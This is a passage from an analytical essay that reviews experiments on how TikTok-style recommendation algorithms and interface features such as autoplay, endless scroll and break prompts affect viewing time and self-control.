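Narayanan called TikTok's recommender standard in 2022. During the fight over the app's sale, Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University likewise told Reuters that the recommender was "very common" and that design and content distinguished the app. The 2025 *OneRec Technical Report* supports them about that period and criticises the lack of a breakthrough in recommender systems in recent years.

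The technology has changed a lot since, but the usual steps (gather candidates, predict responses, add up a score, sort) still describe MixFormer, which improves the prediction step. They describe OneRec less well, because one model both finds the candidates and largely decides their order. Even so, in Kwai's Brazilian system, where the generative model supplied 57% of the videos people saw, its suggestions still had to pass separate ranking models.

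The companies' systems still resemble each other. *HyFormer* (2026), which describes another ByteDance design, observes that industrial systems had "largely converged" on reading the history first and combining the facts afterwards. HyFormer merges the two steps, as MixFormer does, and ByteDance says it now serves billions of users a day. Huang and colleagues tested MixFormer against designs that engineers at Google and Meta had published, and then published their own. Narayanan based his argument that no company could hide a breakthrough for long on this kind of open exchange.

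The leading platforms' algorithms can still fairly be called "standard" in the sense that the companies use related methods and know roughly what their rivals are doing. But the algorithms aren't simple or easy to copy. A small company that read all of these papers still couldn't build the same thing, because training on trillions of interactions requires an enormous audience and a great deal of hardware.

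### TikTok's American joint venture

The sale of TikTok's US business could have helped show how much the algorithm affects viewing, because the algorithm would pass to new owners while the interface and the creators stayed the same. David Choffnes, a computer scientist at Northeastern, had predicted "a sort of slow rot" if a buyer failed to maintain the algorithm.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. The resulting deal, which closed on 22 January 2026, was only a partial sale. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, each took 15% of a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, noted that the deal closely resembled a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

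#### Was the algorithm retrained?

Domino Theory reported that, under the deal, the joint venture was to "retrain, test and update" the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. A White House source said the algorithm was leased. ByteDance kept the full intellectual property rights, according to the staff memo in Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*.

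The best evidence that retraining happened is a March 2026 letter from the joint venture's general counsel to the White House. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, quotes the letter's statement that the company was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. The opinion relies on this to conclude that ByteDance no longer develops the American app, so officials may install it on government phones. This legal judgement is based on the company's own account, and the opinion doesn't describe how far the retraining had gone or whether the new model makes different recommendations.

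Retraining also usually means fitting an existing design to new data, which is a much smaller change than building another algorithm. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* points out that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change how it works on its own authority, or stop updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. In May 2026 Senator Ed Markey wrote to the joint venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, about this dependence on ByteDance. He was worried that ByteDance could slip a malicious change into an urgent security update (Senator Markey's office, 2026). If ByteDance's engineers are still supplying improvements, there is no reason to expect the algorithm to get worse.

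#### Did people watch less?

Public figures from around the time of the deal can't show whether viewing changed. Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture* gives a starting point, with 67% of online Americans aged 12 to 17 using TikTok weekly. A Reuters report that Hiru News carried in July put the number of American users at about 200 million. Both figures measure how many people use the app, which can stay the same even if each person watches less. EMARKETER's figure for daily time in 2026 is only a forecast.

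The app hardly changed for users, who didn't have to download a new one. The Justice Department's lawyers described the American version as "outwardly identical" to the old TikTok. An expert told Harvard Law Today that the American, Chinese and international versions operate in very similar ways.

A better test would compare average viewing time in the United States and in a country such as Britain, where people still use ByteDance's version, for several months before and after the retrained model took over. If viewing time fell only in the United States, that would suggest that the retrained model was worse at keeping people watching. If American viewing time didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the interface and the creators might account for most of the viewing, or the retrained algorithm might be as good as the one it replaced.

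## What happens when personalisation is switched off

Researchers in India, China and Europe have switched off personalisation for people who kept using the same app. These people generally used the app less or reported less trouble controlling their use.

It is harder to say how much of that change is due to the algorithm, because something else always replaces the personalised feed and switching off personalisation often changes other parts of the app too.

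| Where | What replaced the personalised feed | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok in the European Union | Videos popular locally and worldwide | The feed of followed accounts runs newest first, and search favours what is popular in the region |
| Douyin, logged out | Whatever the app shows a guest | People lose the accounts they follow, their messages and the ability to like or comment |
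| An Indian app similar to TikTok | Posts chosen for an invented user with near-average tastes | Nothing, and users didn't know |
| Kuaishou | One random video in about every 250, in an otherwise normal feed | Nothing, and users didn't know |

TikTok lets users in Europe switch off personalisation because of an EU law, the Digital Services Act. Users have to choose this setting themselves, and campaigners in Britain soon asked for the same option, Tubefilter (2023) reported.

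### How much less people watch

The best estimate of the size of the effect comes from an experiment in India. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes the experiment, which ran on a platform with about 200 million users that the paper calls TipTop. From 10 February 2023 until the end of that year, the platform stopped personalising the main feed for 2 million randomly chosen users and kept the normal feed for 6 million others. The platform's terms allow such tests, so users did not have to volunteer and did not know they were taking part.

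TipTop's recommender, like YouTube's, gives each user a position on a map of tastes. For the 2 million users, engineers replaced that position with a random one close to the average user's. Their feeds were therefore not completely random, because the software was still choosing posts to suit an imaginary person with fairly ordinary tastes.

Kalra analysed the 231,814 people who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. These are the averages for the first month of the experiment:

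| | Personalised feed | Feed for an invented user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | about 7 hours | about 4.5 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 212 | −14% |

Without personalisation, time in the app fell from about 14 minutes a day to 9. People also logged in less often, and more of them left the platform altogether. Time fell by 35% but posts viewed fell by only 14%, so people spent about a quarter less time in the app per post viewed. One would expect this if they scrolled past more posts without stopping.

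The effect varied widely between users. Kalra focused mainly on "toxic" posts, meaning rude or abusive ones, and ranked people by how many of these had appeared in their feeds before the experiment. The fifth of users with the most toxic feeds viewed 23% fewer posts once personalisation stopped, while the fifth with the least toxic feeds viewed about as many as before.

Kalra's explanation is that the first group left because an average feed serves people badly when their tastes are far from average. But the second group's feeds also changed a lot, and those people didn't leave. Missing posts they wanted seems to have driven people away more than receiving a few they didn't want, although the experiment wasn't set up to test this.

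TipTop is also an imperfect stand-in for TikTok. Its opening feed consists largely of image posts, many of them greetings and devotional messages that people forward to friends on WhatsApp. Its active users spent about 14 minutes a day on it, compared with about two hours on Kuaishou. If personalisation and a full-screen feed strengthen each other, removing personalisation from TikTok should cause a drop of more than 35%, but the Indian data can't be used to test this.

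In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave active American users of X, formerly Twitter, either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement. X is mostly text, so this again supports only the general direction of the effect.

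The evidence from TikTok is smaller in scale. *For you vs. for everyone* (Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter, 2025) followed 88 TikTok users for two weeks. Participants used the normal feed in the first week and a less personalised one in the second. They completed a daily survey, and the researchers took usage figures from screenshots, which are more reliable than people's own estimates. Participants opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it in the second week.

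The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they went looking for a result. But everyone went through the two weeks in the same order, and nobody stayed on the normal feed for comparison. Filling in a daily survey about TikTok and photographing their usage might well have made people cut down by the second week, whatever the feed contained.

Gong and colleagues planned to measure this problem in a later trial in China, described in *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation* (2025). They would ask students with Android phones for a screenshot of their screen time every week, and students with iPhones for only one, at the end. If weekly reporting changes behaviour by itself, the effect of the treatment should differ between the two groups.

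### More control, less enjoyment

The Amsterdam participants felt better able to regulate their use in the second week, and they enjoyed it less. The lower enjoyment could explain the feeling of control. Someone bored by a dull feed might put the phone down at a sensible hour and report in that evening's survey that they had been in control, even though their self-control hadn't improved and they just had less to resist.

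The Amsterdam study compared only two feeds, so it can't show whether a feed could stay enjoyable without weakening people's control over their viewing. People may regain control without personalisation only because the feed is worse, in which case enjoyment and loss of control go together. But a feed might also be enjoyable while people watch and leave them regretting it afterwards. A different algorithm could then reduce viewing time with little loss of satisfaction.

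*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a larger test with 612 people in the EU. Turning off personalisation for two weeks significantly reduced problematic use of TikTok. Questionnaires on problematic use typically cover things like failed attempts to cut down or neglected sleep, so they measure compulsive use more directly than a count of minutes does. The researchers found no measurable effect on mental health or on how strongly people disliked their political opponents.

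The trial is very likely the one described in SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), and if so, it had a proper comparison group. The conference abstract describes the same two-week design, in which one group used TikTok as normal and another disabled personalisation, and reports that the researchers registered it in advance. It also reports 700 participants. If both figures refer to the same people, about one in eight dropped out of the analysis. That could make the result look better than it was if the people who left were those who strongly disliked the new feed.

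Participants who switched off personalisation also felt that TikTok's algorithm adapted to them less, which confirms that they noticed the change. In a separate survey of 500 Americans by the same researchers, people who felt the algorithm responded to them tended to be in a better mood. The survey can't show which causes which, but it is another hint that switching off personalisation takes away something people like.

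Participants in both European studies knew they had switched off personalisation, a problem that is hard to avoid. Many people already believe that TikTok's algorithm controls them, and they may report feeling more in control as soon as it is gone. Screenshots protect the usage figures from such expectations, but not the answers about control. Kalra's experiment in India gives the cleanest figure for minutes of use because users did not know that anything had changed. Its survey asked about political attitudes and time spent elsewhere rather than control, so the evidence on control comes from people who knew about the change.

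#### Does personalisation make people less patient?

Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, tested whether recommendations affect people's general willingness to give up something now for a later benefit, as they do when they put down a phone at midnight. In a laboratory experiment with about 300 students at two Chinese universities, half turned off recommendations in their short-video apps. Everyone browsed for the same fixed time, then answered questions about their preferences between sooner and later rewards.

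Fixing the viewing time was a good choice because it ruled out longer watching as the cause of any difference between the two groups at the end. The researchers also ran a four-week field experiment with about 200 students, a third of whom turned recommendations off.

Li's *The impact of algorithmic recommendation on patience* found that men became more patient without recommendations, while women's patience didn't change. The paper attributes the difference to men's preference for highly stimulating videos. Li suggested that a feed that supplies something good at once might accustom people to not waiting, but might also put them in a good mood, which can make people more patient.

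The result for men needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers registered the trial in May 2025, two years after it ended, so the registration doesn't show that they had planned to compare men and women. A third of the 200 students in the field experiment is about 65 people, of whom perhaps half were men.

### After personalisation comes back

*A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) describes a test of whether a month without personalisation changes how people use Douyin after personalisation returns. The researchers, including Yu Gao of Peking University, planned for three groups of 75, drawn from university students and the general public. From 31 May to 26 June 2022, one group logged out of their Douyin accounts, another stopped using Douyin completely, and the third carried on as usual.

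*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* found that people who had logged out of Douyin for four weeks used it significantly less afterwards than the comparison group. They also rated their efficiency at work or study higher and thought worse of Douyin. Those who had given it up entirely for the four weeks went back to using it about as much as before, and their mental health scores were lower. Neither group's cognitive ability or opinion polarisation changed.

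An outdated user profile can't by itself explain why switching off personalisation worked better than quitting. Douyin's profile of each user may have become outdated during the month, making the feed worse when they returned. But the accounts of those who quit had also been idle for four weeks, and their use recovered.

A more likely explanation is that the first group used a duller Douyin for the month, came to think less of it and got used to opening it less. People who quit had no such experience and may have missed it. But the groups were very small, and a significant fall in one with no significant change in the other doesn't establish that the two differed.

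The same researchers set out to repeat the experiment with more people. Gao (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, gives a target of 750 participants in three equal groups, with the treatment running from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. The registration carries no results, but the design fixes several weak points. Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, set out the plan in detail:

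- Participants upload a weekly screenshot of the time they spent on every app they used for more than ten minutes, for the four weeks of the treatment and four weeks afterwards.
- A program checks eight times a day whether each participant's account is online.
- Anyone who follows the instructions for the week gets an extra 10 yuan, about $1.40.
- At the end, participants say whether the recommendations got worse after the first month.

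The screenshots are essential because the program can detect only whether an account is logged in. A person who logged out and then watched as a guest for three hours a day would appear to be complying fully. The screenshots will also show whether people moved to other short-video apps. The last item on the list is a direct but subjective check on the stale-profile explanation.

Douyin has a setting that turns off personalisation in one click, which is simpler than logging out. In *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) planned to tell some of 1,200 users either that turning personalisation off can help against overuse or that it broadens what they see, and then to check who turned it off. They expected some people to turn it back on later, and included questions to find out why.

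That possibility limits how far the other experiments' results apply to everyday life. In most of them, researchers asked people to keep personalisation off and sometimes paid them to do so. At home, someone who finds the new feed boring can restore the old one with one tap. The setting is most helpful to people who have already decided to cut down, and it will work for them only while they stick to that decision.

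### Random videos in a normal feed

Replacing a whole feed changes a person's mood, habits and expectations along with the videos. A more precise method is to keep the personalised feed and occasionally insert a video that the algorithm didn't choose. Kuaishou did this with university researchers to produce *KuaiRand*, a public dataset.

From 22 April to 8 May 2022, software altered each list of videos from the recommender with a small, fixed probability, replacing one randomly chosen video with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The pool excluded advertisements and spam, and users weren't aware of the swaps.

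The researchers started with more than 200,000 people and kept the 27,285 who had received at least ten random videos. That gave them 1,186,059 random showings, or about 43 per person. This selection probably skewed the sample towards heavy users, because someone who rarely opened the app had few chances to receive ten random videos.

*Are You Really "Watching" Short Videos?*, an online analysis of a 1,000-person subset, compares recommended videos with random ones. People gave 26.1% of recommended videos a long view, against 8.4% of random ones. Even so, viewers typically left a recommended video after about 11% of its length. For random videos, 60% of showings ended before the viewer had seen 5%.

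A person watching only recommended videos would find about one in four worth a long view, compared with one in twelve if the videos were random. If each skipped video wastes 2 seconds, as in the invented example used earlier for Narayanan's argument, the average wait between good videos rises from about 6 seconds to about 22 without personalisation. That is a big difference, but 22 seconds of swiping isn't very long, and some people would put up with it.

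This is a rough guide. One random video among 250 hardly affects an evening's viewing, whereas a feed made entirely of them might make people leave long before the twelfth swipe. Random videos also set a lower standard than the popular videos shown under the European switch, which would certainly do better than 8.4%. The comparison therefore measures the value of everything the recommender does, including identifying good videos, and not just personalisation.

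Kuaishou also recommends videos in 15 different settings, including a two-column menu of thumbnails and a full-screen feed that plays automatically. If random videos appeared more often in some settings than in others, the setting could explain part of the gap between 26.1% and 8.4%. With enough random showings in both the menu and the full-screen feed, researchers could check whether personalisation helps more in one than in the other, though people choose which of the two to open and may be in different moods when they use each one.

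### What the remaining use measures

TipTop's users spent 35% less time on the platform when it stopped personalising, but it would be wrong to attribute 35% of use to the algorithm or the other 65% to the interface.

The 35% fall partly reflects how easily people can switch to other apps. Kalra's team surveyed more than 8,000 participants, and only those who had seen the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other apps after TipTop's feed changed. If every app had lost personalisation on the same day, people would have had no better feed to move to, and the fall would probably have been smaller. A person's total screen time could also have fallen by much less than 35%.

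For the logged-out Douyin users, part of any fall may come from losing the accounts they followed and the messages from friends that can bring people back to the app. An ideal experiment would switch off personalisation and leave the social functions unchanged. The Indian experiment did this, although TipTop's users rarely follow each other.

Other features of these experiments push the estimate the opposite way, because the software still chose what people saw after personalisation stopped. Chen and colleagues found that the top 0.1% of videos on Kuaishou collect well over half of all views, so a feed of popular videos already contains much of what people would have watched. It also leaves out the worst videos. The loss from switching off personalisation is therefore smaller than the loss from switching off all selection.

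The remaining 65% is an even worse measure of the interface. People with a weak recommender still have other reasons to open the app, such as its creators and trends, boredom on a bus journey or, on TipTop, the need for good-morning pictures to send to relatives. They also have habits formed while the feed was still good. Kalra's figures come from the first month, and those habits may take longer than that to fade. Use may also recover as people learn to search for what they want, since treated users did search more, although from a tiny base.

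The invented four-case example from earlier shows the mistake. In the full-screen feed, switching to the weak algorithm cut viewing from 50 minutes to 30. But people watched for 20 minutes when a menu used the same weak algorithm, so the full-screen interface accounted for only 10 of the 30.

An experiment would have to give participants different screens to supply the missing menu figures. The trial that Gong and colleagues planned for November and December 2025 has the closest design. It would divide about 900 students into four groups for the four weeks before their final exams: recommendations off, a compulsory time limit, both, or neither. The registration has no results yet. The results could show whether the two measures together have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. But a time limit caps how long people can watch without changing how videos reach them, and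 all four groups would swipe through the same feed.

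## What happens when the interface is changed

Other researchers have changed the interface rather than switching off personalisation. They kept people's usual recommendations but removed autoplay, broke up the endless feed, or interrupted people who had been scrolling for a long time.

Most of these changes made people watch less or feel more in control, but the best measurement of viewing time comes from Netflix, which is not a short-video feed. When TikTok tested its own reminder, teenagers' daily use fell by only a minute and a half.

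### Autoplay on Netflix

When a Netflix episode reaches its closing credits, a button for the next one appears. The viewer has to press it if autoplay is off, but if autoplay is on, the next episode starts after five seconds anyway. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers in Chicago randomly assigned 38 people to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days and another 38 to keep it on.

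The participants were American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. A browser extension checked that they kept to their assigned setting. Afterwards they requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who could then compare each person's viewing with the previous six months without relying on anyone's memory.

| Measure | Average before the study | Effect of turning autoplay off |
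|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | about 50 minutes | 21 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 56 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between videos within a session | about 1 minute | 24 seconds longer |
| Gap between sessions | about 18 hours | no clear change |

Both groups watched more than usual during the study, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix. The group without autoplay increased its daily viewing by 21 minutes less than the group that kept it, so the group with autoplay must have added more than 21 minutes a day. If that group started near the average of 50 minutes, it was watching for over 70, and turning autoplay off cut viewing by less than 30%. The session lengths give a similar figure, since 17.6 minutes is 31% of 56.

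Without autoplay, people came back to Netflix about as often but left sooner. The longer gaps between episodes explain very little of the difference, because a session of under an hour has only a few. The rest must come from people deciding to stop, or at least not deciding to go on. One participant said that having to pick up the remote made them notice they had reached the third episode. Before the study, fewer than one in five participants had kept track of how many episodes they watched.

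Some of the 21 minutes may be time when Netflix was playing but nobody was watching. Netflix's records show what it played, and several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep. If someone falls asleep during the first episode, autoplay can add another hour to the record. Turning autoplay off removes that hour without changing what the person did while awake.

The statistics are also less reliable than they look. The researchers compared the difference between the groups with how much each group's average normally changed from one period to the next. This doesn't account for differences in how people react to being in a study, and being in this one seems to have affected everyone's viewing. With 38 people in each group, a few unusual reactions could shift the result by several minutes. The reported direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its exact size.

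Before the study, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Autoplay still seems to have lengthened their viewing. Without knowing the study's results, about half of the group that had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off.

### How far episodes can stand in for clips

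On TikTok, a clip starts by itself once it is on the screen, but the viewer has to swipe to reach it. Otherwise the current clip repeats. In this respect the app resembles Netflix with autoplay turned off, and the Netflix researchers acknowledge that a swipe could count as active consent. Their result therefore can't show how much less people would watch if TikTok's clips didn't start by themselves.

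The two kinds of viewing also differ in how often people have to act. Someone watching 45-minute episodes without autoplay presses a button once per episode. Someone who swipes every 15 seconds does it 180 times in the same period, with a thumb already on the screen. An action repeated that often can become automatic, so that people no longer use it to decide whether to keep watching.

Series made up 86% of the participants' viewing time, so the next video usually continued a story they had already started. Clips in a feed mostly don't continue a story, and people watch them without knowing what comes next. This difference could make a pause less effective on Netflix than in a feed, because viewers want to know what happens, or more effective, because the end of an episode is a natural place to stop.

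The 24-second delay doesn't transfer directly to short-video feeds either. It adds less than 1% to the time taken by a 45-minute episode, but it would last longer than many TikTok clips. The general finding that removing one small action can lengthen a session, even among people who feel in control, does carry over. A short-video feed removes more of these actions than Netflix does, so it probably lengthens sessions too, but estimating by how much requires an experiment on a feed.

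### Tapping to play on TikTok

The closest experiment comes from Turin. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) describes a browser extension that changes TikTok's website but keeps each person's account and recommendations. The extension can make every clip wait for a tap before it plays, and it can stop the feed after a fixed number of clips until the viewer chooses to load more.

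Twenty people aged 21 to 28 tried all four combinations on a tablet, in varying orders. Fifteen currently used TikTok and five had quit within the past six months. The researchers stopped each session after a random interval of 4 to 12 minutes. Participants then estimated how long they had been watching and filled in an 11-item questionnaire about their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results.

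| Version of the feed | Sense of agency (higher means more control) | Average overestimate of time spent | Average time between swipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Page breaks | 4.75 | 277 seconds | 17.1 seconds |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds | 17.2 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds | 17.9 seconds |

Tapping to play clearly raised people's sense of agency. It was also slightly higher with page breaks, but that difference could easily be chance, and adding page breaks to tapping brought no further gain. People swiped a little more slowly in all the altered versions, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

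The time estimates are harder to interpret. People often say that hours pass on TikTok without their noticing, but these participants thought they had been watching for much longer than they had. Sessions averaged about 8 minutes, so an error of 271 seconds is more than half the length of a session. People who overestimate the time should, if anything, stop too early, so correcting the error may not help them leave. Tapping reduced the average error by 71 seconds, but individual errors varied so widely (the standard deviation in the tapping version was 339 seconds) that 20 participants are too few to establish the reduction. Participants also knew after their first session that someone would ask them for an estimate, which doesn't happen in ordinary use.

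Monge Roffarello and De Luca do not conclude that autoplay does more harm than endless scrolling. The version without autoplay required an action for every clip, while the version with page breaks required one only occasionally. The difference in results might therefore reflect how often viewers had to act rather than which feature was changed. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to require action equally often in both versions, for example by asking for a tap only on every tenth clip.

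Requiring a tap to play slows people down, and it also lets them decide from a still image whether to watch. This restores part of the choice that, according to Narayanan, keeps people from watching videos they would never have clicked on. It would also give the recommender a new signal, because declining to play a clip is different from watching it for two seconds.

Participants nevertheless preferred the page breaks. Some said they opened TikTok to get absorbed, and one said that tapping for each clip would be frustrating, while page breaks were only slightly annoying and made them a little more aware of the time. If a platform let people choose, few would probably pick the version that worked best.

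The researchers ended every session, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have stopped sooner. Feeling more in control is still relevant to compulsive use, but a person can feel in control and keep watching, as the Netflix participants did.

#### Does swiping affect self-control?

Swiping itself may make it harder to decide to stop. *Swiping More, Thinking Less* (Jiang and Ma, 2024) reports experiments that separated the act of swiping through a feed from the content of the videos. Swiping reduced analytic thinking, the slow, deliberate kind that people use to overrule a wrong first impression, but the videos' content did not. Swiping seemed to have this effect partly by lowering people's mood.

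If people need deliberate thought to put the phone down, a design that discourages such thought would tend to keep them watching. This is a guess, because Jiang and Ma measured how people reasoned afterwards, not how long they watched.

### Pop-ups, vibrations and black spots

Another way to add friction is to leave the feed alone until someone has been scrolling for a while. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, tested three ways of interrupting people on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. For seven days, 104 Android users in the United States and Britain ran an app that noticed when they had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes without a break. It then chose one of the three at random:

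- A pop-up suggested a break, and the user could dismiss it with a tap.
- The phone vibrated every five seconds, then harder and more often until the vibration was continuous.
- Semi-transparent black spots slowly covered the screen.

The vibrations and spots took three and a half minutes to reach full strength. The researchers thought a gradual nuisance might be harder to ignore than a pop-up and less irritating than a lockout.

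Half the time, people stopped within 7 seconds of seeing the plain pop-up, compared with 28 seconds for the vibrations and 56 for the spots. The difference between the pop-up and the spots was statistically significant, but the difference between the pop-up and the vibrations was not after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People who ignored the pop-up soon came to think less of it, while opinions of the spots held steady for more than two and a half minutes.

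We can't tell from these times how much the interruptions helped, because every user got one. Some people would have stopped in the sixteenth minute anyway. This matters most for the spots, because 90% of them appeared in the final 30 seconds, long after half of the users had left. The spots' median of 56 seconds may not be much better than the median with no interruption.

The payment method is an even bigger problem for the 7-second result. Participants earned 50 pence for each questionnaire, and a questionnaire appeared only once they had stopped scrolling after an interruption. After a day or two, they could have learned that closing the app when the pop-up appeared would earn them money. The researchers mention that payment might have encouraged people to start scrolling again to trigger another questionnaire, but it could just as well have encouraged them to stop.

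In 13.7% of cases, people came back and started their next recorded session within five minutes. That figure is a minimum, because the app recorded only sessions that reached 15 minutes. Someone who closed TikTok, reopened it a minute later and watched for ten minutes would not appear in the data as having returned.

The researchers also asked whether interruptions work best for people who struggle most with self-control. People with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibrations, while the two worked about equally well for people with high self-control. This suggests that a clear message helps those who need it. But the pop-up's advantage over the vibrations was smaller among impulsive people than among others. Impulsive people tend to have low self-control, and the two scores were strongly linked in this sample, so the findings conflict. The recommendation to give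 impulsive users firmer prompts needs better evidence.

#### Earlier work on prompts

Meinhardt and colleagues' summary of previous studies points to a trade-off between how well an intervention works and how willingly people accept it. Time limits and lockouts reduce screen time, but people often dismiss the timers, switch off the reminders or abandon the apps because they feel controlled. Lu and colleagues tried a gentler method, making taps and swipes slightly harder to perform, which also nudged people to use their phones less. Ruiz and colleagues made people interact with each post before they could scroll on. Participants paid more attention to individual posts but found the repetition frustrating, much as the Turin participants disliked tapping for every clip.

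Lee and colleagues disabled several features designed to capture attention, including endless scrolling, and people were 21% less distracted. This is some of the most direct evidence about endless scrolling, but the result is for distraction rather than difficulty stopping, and the effect of scrolling can't be separated from that of the other features.

Effects also tend to fade as people learn to ignore a new prompt. A 2018 study by Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein found that rotating different interventions made them more effective, but that more people then stopped using them. A week is too short to detect much fading, and the pop-up in the 2026 study had already lost some of its novelty because it resembled reminders that TikTok and Instagram use. The spots and vibrations might have done better or worse once their novelty wore off.

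The people who complete such a study are also unusual. Of the 792 who registered, researchers asked 524 to withdraw because they never installed the app, and the main analysis covers only the 104 who encountered all three interruptions. Those 104 scrolled for 15 minutes at a time fairly often and were willing to let researchers monitor their phones and interrupt them. The people who would most resent the interruptions had probably already dropped out.

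### TikTok's 60-minute reminder

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, which it said would help them manage their time. A teenager who reached the limit got a prompt and could easily bypass it or turn the feature off.

TikTok had run its own experiment on the prompts. The result became public by accident in October 2024, when reporters were able to read poorly redacted passages in a lawsuit filed by Kentucky's attorney general. According to the Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%.

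A judge then sealed the complaint. The figure comes from a plaintiff's summary of a company document, and the published accounts don't say how many teenagers took part in the test or how long it lasted. TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, told reporters that the complaint quoted selectively and took outdated documents out of context, but the statement they published didn't give a different figure. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) read the same passages and report the same figure in *States probed TikTok for years*.

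The result is compatible with the 2026 study, in which a similar pop-up got people to stop within seconds. That study measured how soon people stopped after the prompt, while TikTok's test measured their total daily time. If a teenager opens TikTok ten times a day and the prompt ends the seventh visit early, this would be a success by the 2026 study's measure. It would barely affect the daily total, though, because the teenager loses only the rest of one visit and can make up the time on the eighth. Daily minutes are the better measure for anyone concerned about sleep or schoolwork.

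The test was also weak by design, if Kentucky's account is right. The company allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, about 11 minutes a day. An executive allegedly approved the feature on the condition that it had little effect on the company's main measures, and the company judged the feature's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," according to Allyn and colleagues. In a separate lawsuit, the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) quotes an internal TikTok document saying that the company's advertising-based business model "encourages optimization for time spent in the app".

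So the 1.4% is decent evidence that an optional prompt after an hour does very little, but we can't infer much from it about a stronger prompt. It also doesn't show that the interface hardly matters, because teenagers who tapped past the prompt returned to the same full-screen feed.

TikTok also shows people videos that encourage them to take a break. Its chief executive, Shou Chew, cited them in April 2023 as something the company does for people who spend too long on the app. The Kentucky Attorney General (2024) quotes an executive telling colleagues in a recorded meeting that the videos made a good talking point but that research had found them "not altogether effective". They could also backfire, since late-night use rose on the Chinese platform whose celebrities told viewers to go to sleep.

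### A pause between videos

Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, has used a stronger kind of friction. In its lawsuit against TikTok, the State of New Jersey (2024) says that Douyin makes young users wait five seconds between videos once they have spent too long on the app, and limits some of them to 40 minutes a day. The complaint's account of the pause doesn't include its effect on viewing, and no published experiment reports it.

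The invented example from Narayanan's argument shows why a short pause could matter. On the full-screen feed, the viewer spent 38 seconds on five videos and enjoyed 30 of those seconds, or 79%. A five-second wait after every video would add 25 seconds and lower the enjoyable share to 48%, compared with 33% on the menu feed. The pause would remove about two-thirds of the full-screen feed's advantage over the menu, even though the screen would look the same and the recommendations wouldn't change.

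| Invented case | Time enjoyed, no pause | Time enjoyed, five-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| One video in five is good | 79% | 48% |
| Two in five are good | 91% | 66% |

Doubling the share of good videos adds 12 percentage points without the pause and 18 with it, so accurate recommendations matter more to the viewer's enjoyment when moving on takes longer. A platform that had to add pauses would have a stronger reason to improve its algorithm, and could win back some of the viewing it lost. A two-week test would be too short to detect this response.

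### No public test of removing endless scroll

A platform could settle much of this by giving a random 1% of users a feed that ends, or one that stops every 20 videos, and comparing their viewing with other users' over several months. No such test appears to be public. The Netflix researchers listed endless scrolling among the features whose effects still needed measuring, and ShareChat's published experiment compared layouts rather than an endless feed with a finite one.

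Facebook researchers wanted to identify and change features that could make use hard to control, including autoplay and "endless scroll", according to internal documents described by Egypt Independent. Egypt Independent does not report whether anyone tested a version without them. NBC Palm Springs (2026), covering the same documents, lists measures Meta says it has introduced since, such as time limits, break reminders and reduced overnight notifications for teenagers, all of which leave the endless feed in place.

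TikTok has the technical means to test a feed without endless scrolling. In 2021 it kept about 15 million Americans, 10% of its US users, on an older version of its recommender to find out whether a safer feed was less addictive, according to a confidential document described by The Next Web. That test changed the algorithm, but TikTok could withhold endless scrolling from users in the same way.

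Some companies have changed the interface for teenagers without publishing the effects. YouTube says autoplay is off by default on its videos for teens, according to Platformer's *Why the infinite-scroll childhood may be coming to an end*. Comparing teenagers' viewing just before and after the change, with 18-year-olds as a rough control, could have given a useful estimate of its effect. Under a settlement with US states, Meta will prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use and let parents disable autoplay, according to DesignRush. Usage data could show whether the prompts keep working after the first week, if Meta releases the data or lets outside researchers analyse it.

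### The missing comparison with a weaker algorithm

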